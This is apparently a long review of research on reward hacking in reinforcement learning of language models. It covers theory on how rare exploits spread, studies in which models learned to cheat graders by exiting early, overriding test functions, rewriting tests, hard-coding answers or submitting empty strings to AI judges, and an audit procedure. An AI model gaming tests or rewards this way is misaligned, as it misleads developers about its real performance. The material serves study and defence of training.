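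The main theorem of Shang and colleagues shows that a response with a middling reward can delay training from reaching the best one. Let y* be the best response and y_med a response whose reward is above the starting average but below the best, and let every other response have a reward below that average. If y_med starts out much more probable than y*, the logit of y_med rises faster despite its smaller advantage, and the probability of y* falls. The policy becomes concentrated on y_med, where the gradient almost vanishes. For any time T, if the starting probability of y* is small enough, training takes more than T longer to reach y* than it would with a reward that gives y_med the minimum.

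With the middling reward in place, training takes a time of at least order 1/π₀(y*)^(14/13), where π₀(y*) is the starting probability of the best response, y*. Without the middling reward, it takes at most order 1/π₀(y*). At a starting probability of 1 in a million, these bounds differ by a factor of about 3, ignoring the unknown constants. The theorem therefore guarantees a long delay only when y* is extremely rare at the start, though the actual delay can be much longer than the bound.

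How much longer depends on details that seem minor. In the coding example, hard-coding is the middling response and replacing the test function is the better one. The calculation here leaves out C and again treats failed attempts as a single response. In a numerical solution of the exact-gradient equations, hard-coding reaches half of all responses after about 160 units, and replacing the test function reaches half after roughly 700. If hard-coding earned nothing, replacing the test function would reach half after about 560. A developer who fixes the grader so that hard-coding no longer passes would therefore cause training to reach the more effective exploit sooner.

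Suppose instead that the failures are a great many unrelated texts, whose logits hardly move. Once hard-coding has most of the probability, the failures' share shrinks as 1/(0.3t). Let ρ be the probability of replacing the test function divided by that share. Then dρ/dt = 2ρ²/t, so 1/ρ, which begins in the hundreds, falls by only 2 each time t grows by a factor of e. Replacing the test function would overtake hard-coding only after more than 10^100 units, even though the rewards and starting rates are the same in both versions. Real failed attempts share parameters and so fall together to some extent, but p₀ alone is not enough to tell where a real model lies between these extremes.

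Shang and colleagues simulated the theorem's setting with rewards of 1 for the best response, 0.8 for the second-best and −1 for the rest. The policy first concentrated on the second-best response and stalled there. The stall lasted longer when the best response had a lower initial probability. Training with sampled gradients showed similar trends.

They also tested the idea on a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO to follow two added instructions per prompt, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave 1 only if it followed both. When the starting model followed one instruction noticeably more often than the other, the per-instruction reward could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When it followed both about equally often, either reward tended to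 work. In some cases with very unequal starting rates, however, the model quickly learned both instructions from the per-instruction reward and failed to learn them from the all-or-nothing reward.

### When wrong rewards on rare responses matter

The growth equation suggests that a grader's mistakes on very improbable responses make little difference for a long time. Shang and colleagues prove a version of this for a wider class of policies. In a linear softmax policy, each response has a feature vector φ(y), and its logit is the inner product of φ(y) with the parameters. Let the proxy and the true reward differ only on a set Z of responses, by at most Δ, and let B be the length of the longest feature vector. If the starting model's total probability for Z satisfies

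π₀(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ e^(10B²T)),

then training on the proxy and training on the true reward produce policies that stay within ε of each other up to time T. The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses. The result holds for exact gradients, so it doesn't rely on the rare responses going unsampled.

Because of the exponential, the guarantee covers only a very short period of training. If B = 1, Δ = 1, the tolerance ε is 0.01, and the exploit starts with probability 1 in a million, the condition holds only up to T ≈ 1. For the guarantee to cover 100 units, the starting probability would have to be about 1 in 10^436. In the two-response calculation, an exploit that starts at 1 in a million stays rare for nearly 500,000 units.

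The gap arises because the theorem has to cover responses with overlapping features. In the general form of the growth equation, the logit of response y also moves because of every other response z, at the rate

π(z) A(z) ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where the brackets denote the inner product. This term doesn't contain y's own probability. A common response with a positive advantage can therefore raise a rare one steadily, whether or not the rare one ever earns a reward of its own. If the features of exploits B and C have an inner product of 0.5 and all feature vectors have length 1, then a rise of 4 in B's logit through B's own rewards adds 2 to C's, which makes C about seven times more likely relative to responses that share no features with B. Similarity to something that training already rewards may thus matter more for C than its own reward does, and a bare starting rate doesn't measure similarity.

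Shang and colleagues tried to turn the result into a better score for reward models, with mixed success. The usual score is ranking accuracy, the share of examples in which a reward model ranks the preferred response highest. They trained four language models with 13 reward models and measured how well several scores predicted the resulting gains. Ignoring mistakes on responses that scored below the policy's average usually improved the prediction. Weighting examples by the probability of their responses did not consistently help, so errors on improbable responses were probably not the main reason ranking accuracy predicts poorly. Even the better scores had correlations below 0.4 with the gains, and some correlations were negative.

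### From time units to a real run

Nobody can convert these time units directly into training steps for a neural network, because how strongly one update moves the probability of a response varies with the architecture, the optimiser and the response. The ratios between the times are more useful. Suppose that in some run an exploit that started at 1 in 100 responses reached half of all responses after 30 steps. By the row for groups of eight, a similar exploit that started at 1 in 1,000 would take around 260 steps, and one that started at 1 in a million around 260,000. These estimates assume that the exploits don't compete, that the grader always accepts them and that reinforcing related responses doesn't make them more likely.

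The estimate also depends on the assumption of a single prompt. When a run rotates through 1,000 prompts, the correct answer to one of them gets direct reinforcement in only one group out of 1,000. If the model learns a trick that works on every prompt as one general habit, every group can reinforce it, and the model can learn it up to 1,000 times as fast. *Physics of RL* studies a related case with a toy model of reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to get reward instead of about the task. In that model, more diverse training can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales. This result comes from equations and involves no language model, but it suggests that a single-prompt calculation overestimates how long training needs to reach exploits that work on every prompt.

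The example run is probably too short to sample exploit C, but some runs are far longer. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning campaign with more than 100 million rollouts over four weeks. If C's rate stayed at 1 in a million, a run of that size would contain about 100 examples of it. Those examples might not be enough to make C more common, because by the growth equation each one would raise C's rate only slightly, and updates on all the other responses might lower it.

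### Low reward variance slows everything

The results so far assume a separate logit for each response or linear features. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on training time for any policy that writes text token by token with a softmax, including neural networks. The bound depends on reward variance, the variance of the reward across the policy's own responses to a prompt. This variance is low if every likely response gets nearly the same reward, even if the reward model ranks all possible responses perfectly.

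They show that the time needed for an expected reward to rise by a fixed amount is at least of order

(average reward variance of the starting model)^(−1/3).

The average is over the training prompts, and the order omits constants that depend on the network, the response length, the size of the rise and the KL penalty. A low variance makes the gradient small. The proof shows that it also keeps the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

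The theorem uses the variance of the training reward, but it limits how fast the expected value of any reward function can rise. For a function that gives 1 to exploits and 0 to everything else, the expected value is the rate of exploits, so the theorem also limits how fast exploits can spread. If the only rewarded response is an exploit with probability 1 in a million, the variance is about one millionth and the bound is 100 times a constant. At 1 in 1,000, it is 10 times the same constant. The bound grows much more slowly with rarity than 1/p₀ because it has to hold for every architecture.

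The bound is even less useful for a training run that is going well. Prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails have high variance, so they raise the average variance over the training set. The theorem then allows fast progress, including progress toward an exploit. Low variance isn't a useful safeguard either, because it slows the intended improvement along with the exploits.

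A second theorem shows that accuracy can't make up for low variance. For any starting policy with a separate logit for each response, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it rise quickly. The inaccurate one gives its highest reward, by a clear margin, to a single response that is good. A third theorem shows that which reward model works better can depend on the starting policy, because a reward model may give clearly different rewards to the likely responses of one language model but not to those of another.

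Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a language model they first fine-tuned on instructions. A strong existing reward model served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of preference data, and made a sixth by compressing the true reward's values without changing any ranking. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its reward variance on the starting model's responses was 0.111, compared with between 0.314 and 0.630 for the other five. Training with it raised true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. Over the first couple of epochs, training with one of the imperfect reward models outperformed training with the true reward.

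After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in training reward and 0.83 with the rise in true reward. The reward models' accuracy on the starting model's own responses had correlations of −0.76 and −0.28 with the same two measures. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate but to make training slow, so the negative correlations may not hold in general. The average of variance and accuracy best predicted the rise in true reward, with a correlation of 0.94.

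The later part of those runs is more relevant to reward hacking. When training on an imperfect reward model continued long enough, the true reward levelled off sooner than it did when training used the true reward itself, and it could start to fall. In a separate comparison of public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every starting model produced the largest rise in proxy reward. High variance speeds up training towards whatever the reward model favours, but this model was inaccurate, and the rise didn't carry over to the true reward.

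Most of these runs used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards. GRPO does, and if rewards within a group are uniformly squeezed together, this division largely cancels the effect, so the sixth reward model might be less of a handicap there. The division doesn't help when all rewards in a group are equal, as they usually are when the only rewarded response is a rare exploit.

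### The covariance form

Evolutionary biologists have a way of describing selection that needs no model of how the population reproduces. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, gives the change in the average of a trait in a population from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for a model in training. The population consists of all pairs of a prompt and a response, weighted by probability. Each pair has a trait score s, which could be 1 for an exploit and 0 otherwise, and a weight ω, its probability after the update divided by its probability before. The average trait T_t at step t then changes by

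ΔT_t = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The covariance is the effect of selection. The average rises if the update made responses with a high trait score more probable. The second term covers changes in the scores themselves. This term is zero for exploits, because whether a given response replaces the test function doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it.

For the exploit and the single failed attempt from the start of this section, a short exact-gradient update gives a covariance of 2Dp²(1 − p)² per unit of time, which matches the growth law. The covariance between reward and the exploit is Dp(1 − p), so a rare exploit grows at only about 2p times that covariance. The Price equation is often summarised as saying that a trait spreads in proportion to its covariance with reward, which is only loosely true under policy gradients. Mann's *The Price Equation Since Price* extends the equation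 from numerical traits to categories, describing how the whole distribution of types changes. That form would suit several competing exploits.

Selection can change how common a trait is even when the reward doesn't target it. Soubki and colleagues call such a trait a hitchhiker. They demonstrated the effect with a table of 512 prompts, each with 16 possible responses. A hidden quality determined a response's chance of reward, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, positively correlated traits became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer. A trait that no response had couldn't spread.

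In their experiment with a language model, the trait was close to an exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included a hint suggesting an answer, and the hints were right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a test. Models whose hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time ignored them, as did models trained without hints. The example question has four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. The sum of the estimated covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

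In a further test, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base over 20 updates on mathematics problems. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, so the features' scores for a given response couldn't change. The estimated and observed changes had a correlation of 0.98. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally rose, and those that correlated negatively generally fell. Nearly all the change happened within the first three to five updates, while accuracy continued to improve. The initial correlation gave the direction of the change but not its size.

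With fixed scores, the equation follows from the definition of an average, so this close agreement is not evidence for an empirical law of training. The experiments mainly test whether a limited number of samples can estimate the equation's terms. Computing the weight ω also requires the updated model, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as accounting for changes between checkpoints (saved versions of the model), not as forecasting them. Forecasting requires an extra assumption about how the covariance itself changes. The growth law at the start of this section is one such assumption, and its predictions depend on each response having a separate logit and on the gradients being exact.

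Others are working on that missing piece. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a qualitative account, in which training makes a pattern of thought more common to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that gets it selected, and the pattern's prior probability also affects how common it ends up. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research and its co-authors checked the framework across several reinforcement learning pipelines, and present it as common ground for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

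Sample size limits any covariance-based estimate for a rare exploit. A sample of 1,000 responses will contain an exploit with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 about once, and will almost certainly miss one with a frequency of 1 in a million. If the exploit is missing from the sample, its estimated covariance is exactly zero, however strongly the grader would reward it. The growth equation is also unreliable for rare exploits, because its most important input is p₀, and a tenfold error in p₀ produces about a tenfold error in the predicted time.

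## Finding out which exploits the starting model already knows

Before any grader scores a response, pretraining and fine-tuning set p₀, the rate at which the starting model writes an exploit. They can give the model knowledge of an exploit, an inclination to use it and the skill to make it work. A model can have one of these without the others.

A model knows about exploit C, the early exit from the coding example, if it describes the trick when asked how a program could pass its tests without being correct. It can carry C out if it writes code that gets past the actual grader when told to use the trick. Its inclination is how often it tries C when nobody has mentioned it, a rate that the next section calls propensity and treats as a measured quantity. Two models can both have an unprompted rate near zero, one perhaps because its training data contained nothing like the trick, and the other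 because it can carry the trick out but needs a hint in the prompt to try it.

### Exploits learned from documents

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models knowledge of particular exploits and then trained them in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. They supplied the knowledge either by continuing pretraining on synthetic documents that described the exploits, mixed in various proportions with ordinary pretraining text, or by describing the exploits in the prompt. They mainly studied how models that had learned to hack then misbehaved in unrelated tests. But the design also separates knowing about an exploit from using it, because the documents only describe the exploits, and the model isn't rewarded for using them until reinforcement learning.

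*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reproduces the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, because outsiders can't rerun it on Anthropic's models. The researchers generated about 70,000 documents describing three exploits, in the style of news articles, research papers and blog posts. The first is exploit C, the second returns an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with, and the third plants a configuration file that the testing tool loads automatically. The models were trained on these documents with no other text mixed in, then went through a short stage of instruction tuning, and finally reinforcement learning on programming-contest problems with a grader vulnerable to all three exploits.

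The documents did teach the models about the exploits. When the researchers asked general questions about reward hacking, the document-trained models mentioned one of the three exploits 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models. In coding tasks that didn't describe the exploits, the document-trained models used them very rarely, and the original models never did. That was enough for the two Olmo models to learn to hack in every run, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

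The GPT-OSS models were able to use the exploits. When Golechha and colleagues described the exploits in the prompt and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack at most of the KL penalty settings. All four also learned to hack in another set of runs, where the researchers accidentally combined the documents with that prompt. The smaller Olmo model learned to hack under all six prompt wordings they compared, and it learned soonest under those that encouraged hacking. The contrast between Olmo and GPT-OSS may not be due to the pretrained models, since the Olmo models came straight from pretraining and mid-training (a later stage of continued pretraining on selected data), while OpenAI had already put the GPT-OSS models through its full post-training.

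Text about reward hacking can change how inclined a model is to hack, even if the text contains no instructions. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one set in a fictional world where Claude often hacks its rewards and the other in a world where it never does. Neither set contained an example of hacking. The researchers trained pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited exaggeration or padding, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone. In the largest model of an internal series, hacking rose from 4.7% of responses to 9.1% after training on the documents in which Claude hacks, and fell to 3.5% after training on the documents in which it never does. In a separate Haiku model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% or fell to 2.9%. Two models in the series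 did not fit this pattern. One showed no rise, and the other, which often strayed from the task anyway, showed no fall. The judging criteria were also loose enough to count some harmless responses as hacking, so the differences are more informative than the rates themselves.

A stricter test in the same work used exploit B, replacing the test function. The prompt included the grading code, with comments pointing out its weakness, so the relevant information was available to every model. After light reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, the Haiku model trained on the documents in which Claude hacks tried to replace the function in 0.09% of responses and succeeded in 0.03%. The comparison models tried in 0.02% and 0.01% and never succeeded. Counting only working exploits would therefore have missed about two thirds of the first model's attempts. More realistic post-training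 reduced attempts to zero or to a rate within error of zero, though weaker effects on subtler behaviour, such as political flattery, sometimes survived.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a similar effect when they pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced a general measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and post-training weakened the effect without removing it. The researchers did not measure reward hacking specifically.

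A model's stated beliefs about hacking can also change without the expected change in behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model expressed this belief under direct questioning, adversarial prompts and debate. The researchers hoped the belief would stop the model from becoming more broadly misaligned as it learned to hack, but it didn't. Asking a model for its views on exploits is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

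### Exploits learned from demonstrations

Examples of cheating teach a model more directly, and developers can include them by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the file that holds the problem and the file that tests the answer, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the target to something easier, or making the test always return True. The researchers can compute the true reward exactly, but they did not use it in training.

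The researchers first applied reinforcement learning to eight off-the-shelf models. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. As is common practice, they kept every solution that passed its tests. But o4-mini occasionally passed by rewriting the test when it couldn't find an answer. These cheats made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples kept, or fewer than 200.

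The fine-tuned models started reinforcement learning with a cheating rate of almost zero. The rate then rose to 80–90% during training for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and was more than 96% in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the same data, stayed near zero, and two smaller models, Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and reran the training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and true reward rose to about 0.78, the best of any condition they tried.

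To test whether the resistant models had seen too few cheats, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. All three small models they tested began cheating earlier when the share of cheats was higher. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% at every share, even at 5%, or 100 cheats. The same model had stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on the larger dataset, which contained nearly twice that number. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the share of cheats in the fine-tuning data matters more than their number.

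The demonstrations may also determine which exploit training finds. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost exclusively by disabling the test, as o4-mini had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without any demonstrations, always changed the target instead. The two models also differ in size, so the demonstrations may not be the whole explanation.

On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the trained models used yet another exploit, hard-coding the answers to visible tests. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an AI monitor found cheating in 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 4% in the original model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 3% to 38%. Reward for one exploit made another more common, which is the effect of shared parameters described in the previous section. A developer who finds only exploit B in the fine-tuning data should therefore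 expect a higher rate of exploit A.

### Differences between model families

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI tried to produce reward hacking by reinforcement learning and at first mostly failed. The group built about 750 coding problems, each with a grader that accepts one of 26 types of exploit. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. Across many variations of the training, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

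The group then fine-tuned models on 371 worked examples covering 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new ones. When not told, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. The two models were about equally skilled but differed in inclination. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request, although for a few types, such as replacing part of a program with a mock version, it also seemed to add the skill.

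Whether a model learns to hack depends on its family, but also on whether it has seen descriptions or worked examples of hacking, and on what the prompt reveals. GPT-OSS models are therefore not consistently more prone to hacking than Qwen models. GPT-OSS failed to learn hacking from documents in the UK institute's runs, and Qwen3-8B cheated almost all the time in Countdown-Code after fewer than 200 demonstrations. A developer has to test the particular starting model with the particular prompts and grader.

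### Amplifying old behaviour or building new behaviour

In most of these experiments, the data or the prompt introduced the exploits, and reinforcement learning made them common. Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning can do more than make existing behaviors more common. If it can't, training can't find an exploit that the starting model never samples, and a developer could in principle list every exploit in advance.

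Most of the evidence comes from honest problem-solving and uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p per attempt solves it within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p = 0.01, this probability is 1% for one attempt and more than 99.99% for 1,000 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for amplification in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at k = 128. In one of their own training runs, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1%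 to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The problems a trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those the original could solve. The original also gave high probability to the trained model's responses, though they checked this on only two problems. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised the whole pass@k curve.

The best-known reply is ProRL, in which Liu and colleagues (2025) trained for much longer than usual. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL extended what a model could solve on tasks where the original was weak, such as puzzles with letter shapes. For a cleaner case, Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for a factory puzzle, so that no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. Their starting model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each, and reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress.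 They then gave partial credit for each test passed, which raised the model's success rate above zero, and switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems, and then its success rate climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. Under the growth equation, a rare response with a high reward also stays rare for a long time and then quickly becomes common.

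More recent work has found both outcomes. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) pretrained a small model on single steps of a symbol-rewriting game, then trained it with a reward for the final answer only. The problems were too long to solve step by step within the length limit. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, while the trained model had learned to merge several steps into one and reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications for programs. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed in 256 attempts, and missed only one that the starting model solved. By contrast, *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) credits reinforcement learning mainly with making models finish their answers and succeed more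 reliably. On 276 competition mathematics problems, it finds that training increased the share of solvable problems by a net of at most about 2 percentage points.

Part of the conflict arises because totals combine gains with losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a starting model failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them during training but lost the ability to solve others it had solved before, so the total could fall even as it learned to solve new problems. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, attribute the losses to forgetting. Long training on hard problems expands the range of problems a model can solve in unfamiliar domains, where it has little to forget, but can shrink that range in domains that pretraining covered well.

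In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all the pretraining data of some very small models. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only on problems harder than those in pretraining. It did so most consistently when the training problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining and the model still occasionally solved them. In another experiment, the models could transfer their skills to a new type of story problem if it had made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not if it had made up 0.1%.

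*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how little separates the two outcomes. Qu taught three small models two operations on strings of digits, each on its own, and all three could perform either operation almost perfectly. Some models also saw 100 examples of sequences that combined the two. Qu then used reinforcement learning to reward only correct combined sequences.

| Starting model | Combined examples | Solved within 64 attempts, before training | First-attempt success, before | First-attempt success, after |
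|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | none | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 18.0% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 63.3% | 54.8% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 7.3% | 4.6% | 31.1% |

Qu found that the starting Gemma model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. It happened to have no such successes on the test problems, so the skill looks as if training created it from nothing. Reinforcement learning amplified a few lucky combinations into a general skill, and Yue's side can call this amplification while ProRL's side can call it a new ability. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning builds new combinations only when the model already has the component skills.

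A small change may also be enough to turn an old ability into a new one. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had an untrained model write solutions to competition problems, but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Forcing the untrained model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. Making the untrained model's most likely responses even more likely, without using the trained model, brought no consistent gain on these problems.

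### What the dispute means for exploits

If Yue and colleagues are right, the exploits to worry about are those the starting model already produces, however rarely, and a large enough sample will contain them. New exploits would then enter mainly through fine-tuning on another model's outputs. This fits Countdown-Code, where the cheats came from o4-mini. It also fits *MATH-Beyond* (2025), where two models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning solved 59% and 66% of the problems their base models had failed, while models trained by reinforcement learning made only modest gains.

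If reinforcement learning can also combine skills, failing to find a complete exploit in the starting model is less reassuring. A coding model may be able to search a file system, read a file and print its contents, but never have combined these skills to copy the expected answers from the grader's directory. One lucky combination in a few thousand rollouts could be enough, as it was for Gemma. Partial credit makes this more likely. A grader that rewards each test passed also rewards hard-coding a single answer, so training can progress from hard-coding one answer to hard-coding them all. A developer's own grader, with its particular files and quirks, may also be the kind of unfamiliar setting in which reinforcement learning has most often extended a model's abilities.

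The amplification view is the better guide for a short run with an all-or-nothing reward, because such a run can't reinforce what it doesn't sample. Even there, a limit such as k = 1,024 is too low for exploits that work on every prompt, since every rollout in the run is another chance to find them. An exploit that appears in 1 of every 1,000 samples has a 36% chance of not appearing in 1,024 samples, but it would appear about 77 times in the example run's 76,800 rollouts.

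### Checking a particular starting model

A developer can begin by searching the training data, if it is available. Useful search terms include code fragments such as an exit call with code 0 or a function that always returns True, the names of testing tools' configuration files, and ordinary phrases about fooling tests. For fine-tuning data, developers should also run every example that passed the original grader through a stricter correctness check, because a filter based on the original grader keeps successful cheats. Khalifa and colleagues recommend this check partly because it only has to be done once. Olmo's pretraining data is public, but most developers who start from someone else's model can't search the data it was pretrained on.

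The next step is to ask the model general questions, such as how a program might pass a test suite without being correct, and note which exploits it mentions without being told about them. The developer then describes each known exploit in the prompt, tells the model to use it, and runs the resulting code against the real grader and a stricter one. Code that passes only the real grader contains either a working exploit or an unintentional error that the tests missed, so someone has to read a sample of these cases. EleutherAI found that weak tests accounted for many of the apparent hacks in its early runs.

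Finally, the developer samples responses without mentioning exploits. The samples should use the prompts, system message and sampling temperature of the planned run, since Qu's test problems did not reveal the successes among the training problems. Failed attempts are worth counting as well as successful ones. If the model carries out an exploit on request but never unprompted, as Qwen 3 32B mostly did with EleutherAI's exploits, a change to the prompt or a few contaminated examples could quickly make it common. An exploit that the model can't carry out even with a full description is a less immediate concern, at least until the model becomes more capable. If the samples contain an exploit that the model never mentioned when asked, the questions were incomplete.

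That last case may be the usual one early in training. In later work on warning signs, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and examined its reasoning at several points. Among 56 exploits from an early checkpoint, 62.5% came with no exploit-related words in the reasoning. The model seemed to have been trying to solve the problem and to have written exploitative code by accident. By a later checkpoint, the share of exploits without such words had fallen to 16.7%. The researchers also estimated the rate of exploits by starting the model off with reasoning about how to cheat, but early in training these estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low. A model can't list an exploit that it would commit only by mistake, and asking it to cheat deliberately doesn't measure how often it would write the same code by accident.

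The procedure also covers only exploits that someone thought of or happened to sample, and it describes the model at one moment. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that models in coding runs learned to recognise the gap between the tests and the task during reinforcement learning, before they hacked consistently. Deng and colleagues compared starting models and found that those with a higher unprompted rate did not always start hacking earlier.

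Some differences between models don't show in any of these checks. In one experiment by Hu and colleagues at Anthropic, supervised training had reduced reasoning about reward to very low levels in every model. After further training in a toy environment that encouraged hacking, the models that had earlier been trained on the documents in which Claude hacks reasoned about reward far more than the others. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B were fine-tuned on the same data and had the same near-zero rate of cheating before reinforcement learning, but only Qwen went on to cheat.

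## Measuring how often each exploit will be sampled and rewarded

Exposure combines how often the model writes an exploit with how often the grader rewards it:

exposure = N × p × a,

where N is the number of rollouts per training step, p is the exploit's propensity and a is its acceptance rate. The result is the number of rewarded exploits to expect in each step at the start of training. The unprompted samples described in the previous section give p, and a developer can measure a by submitting the exploit to the grader on many problems. How much each reward then changes the model depends on its advantage.

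Lyu and colleagues proposed this forecast and tested it in 46 training runs.

### A test with fourteen planted exploits

All of these runs trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and an AI judge graded its answers to mathematics problems by comparing them with reference answers. Earlier studies had found that such judges sometimes accept empty answers. Lyu and colleagues tracked fourteen kinds of empty answer, including a lone "{", the single word "True", a fake system notice, and a claim to have proved the answer with no working shown. A rule-based checker that was not used in training determined which answers were correct.

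On its own, this model wrote such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted all of them. The researchers therefore planted the exploits by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with exploits. Each kind of exploit had its own fixed string, which replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the answers. They made three starting models and rotated the shares so that every exploit had each share once. The judge's acceptance rate for a string stayed the same across the three models while the propensity changed, so the researchers could separate the effects of the two.

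To measure acceptance, they gave every judge each string as the answer to 471 problems. They used the exact strings because a string's acceptance rate could differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points. To measure propensity, they drew 4,000 responses from each starting model at each of two levels of difficulty. That is about 5% of the responses in one training run.

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each. Of these, 24 covered every combination of four judges, three starting models and two levels of difficulty. Another nine tested three more judges on hard problems, and the last three, described in the first section, used a starting model without planted exploits. An exploit took hold, by the five-point threshold described earlier, in 12 of the 21 runs that had both planted exploits and hard problems, and in none of the other 15.

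| Score known before training | Put the first exploited kind at the top | Separated exploited kinds from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 runs | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 runs | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank kinds | 0.379 |

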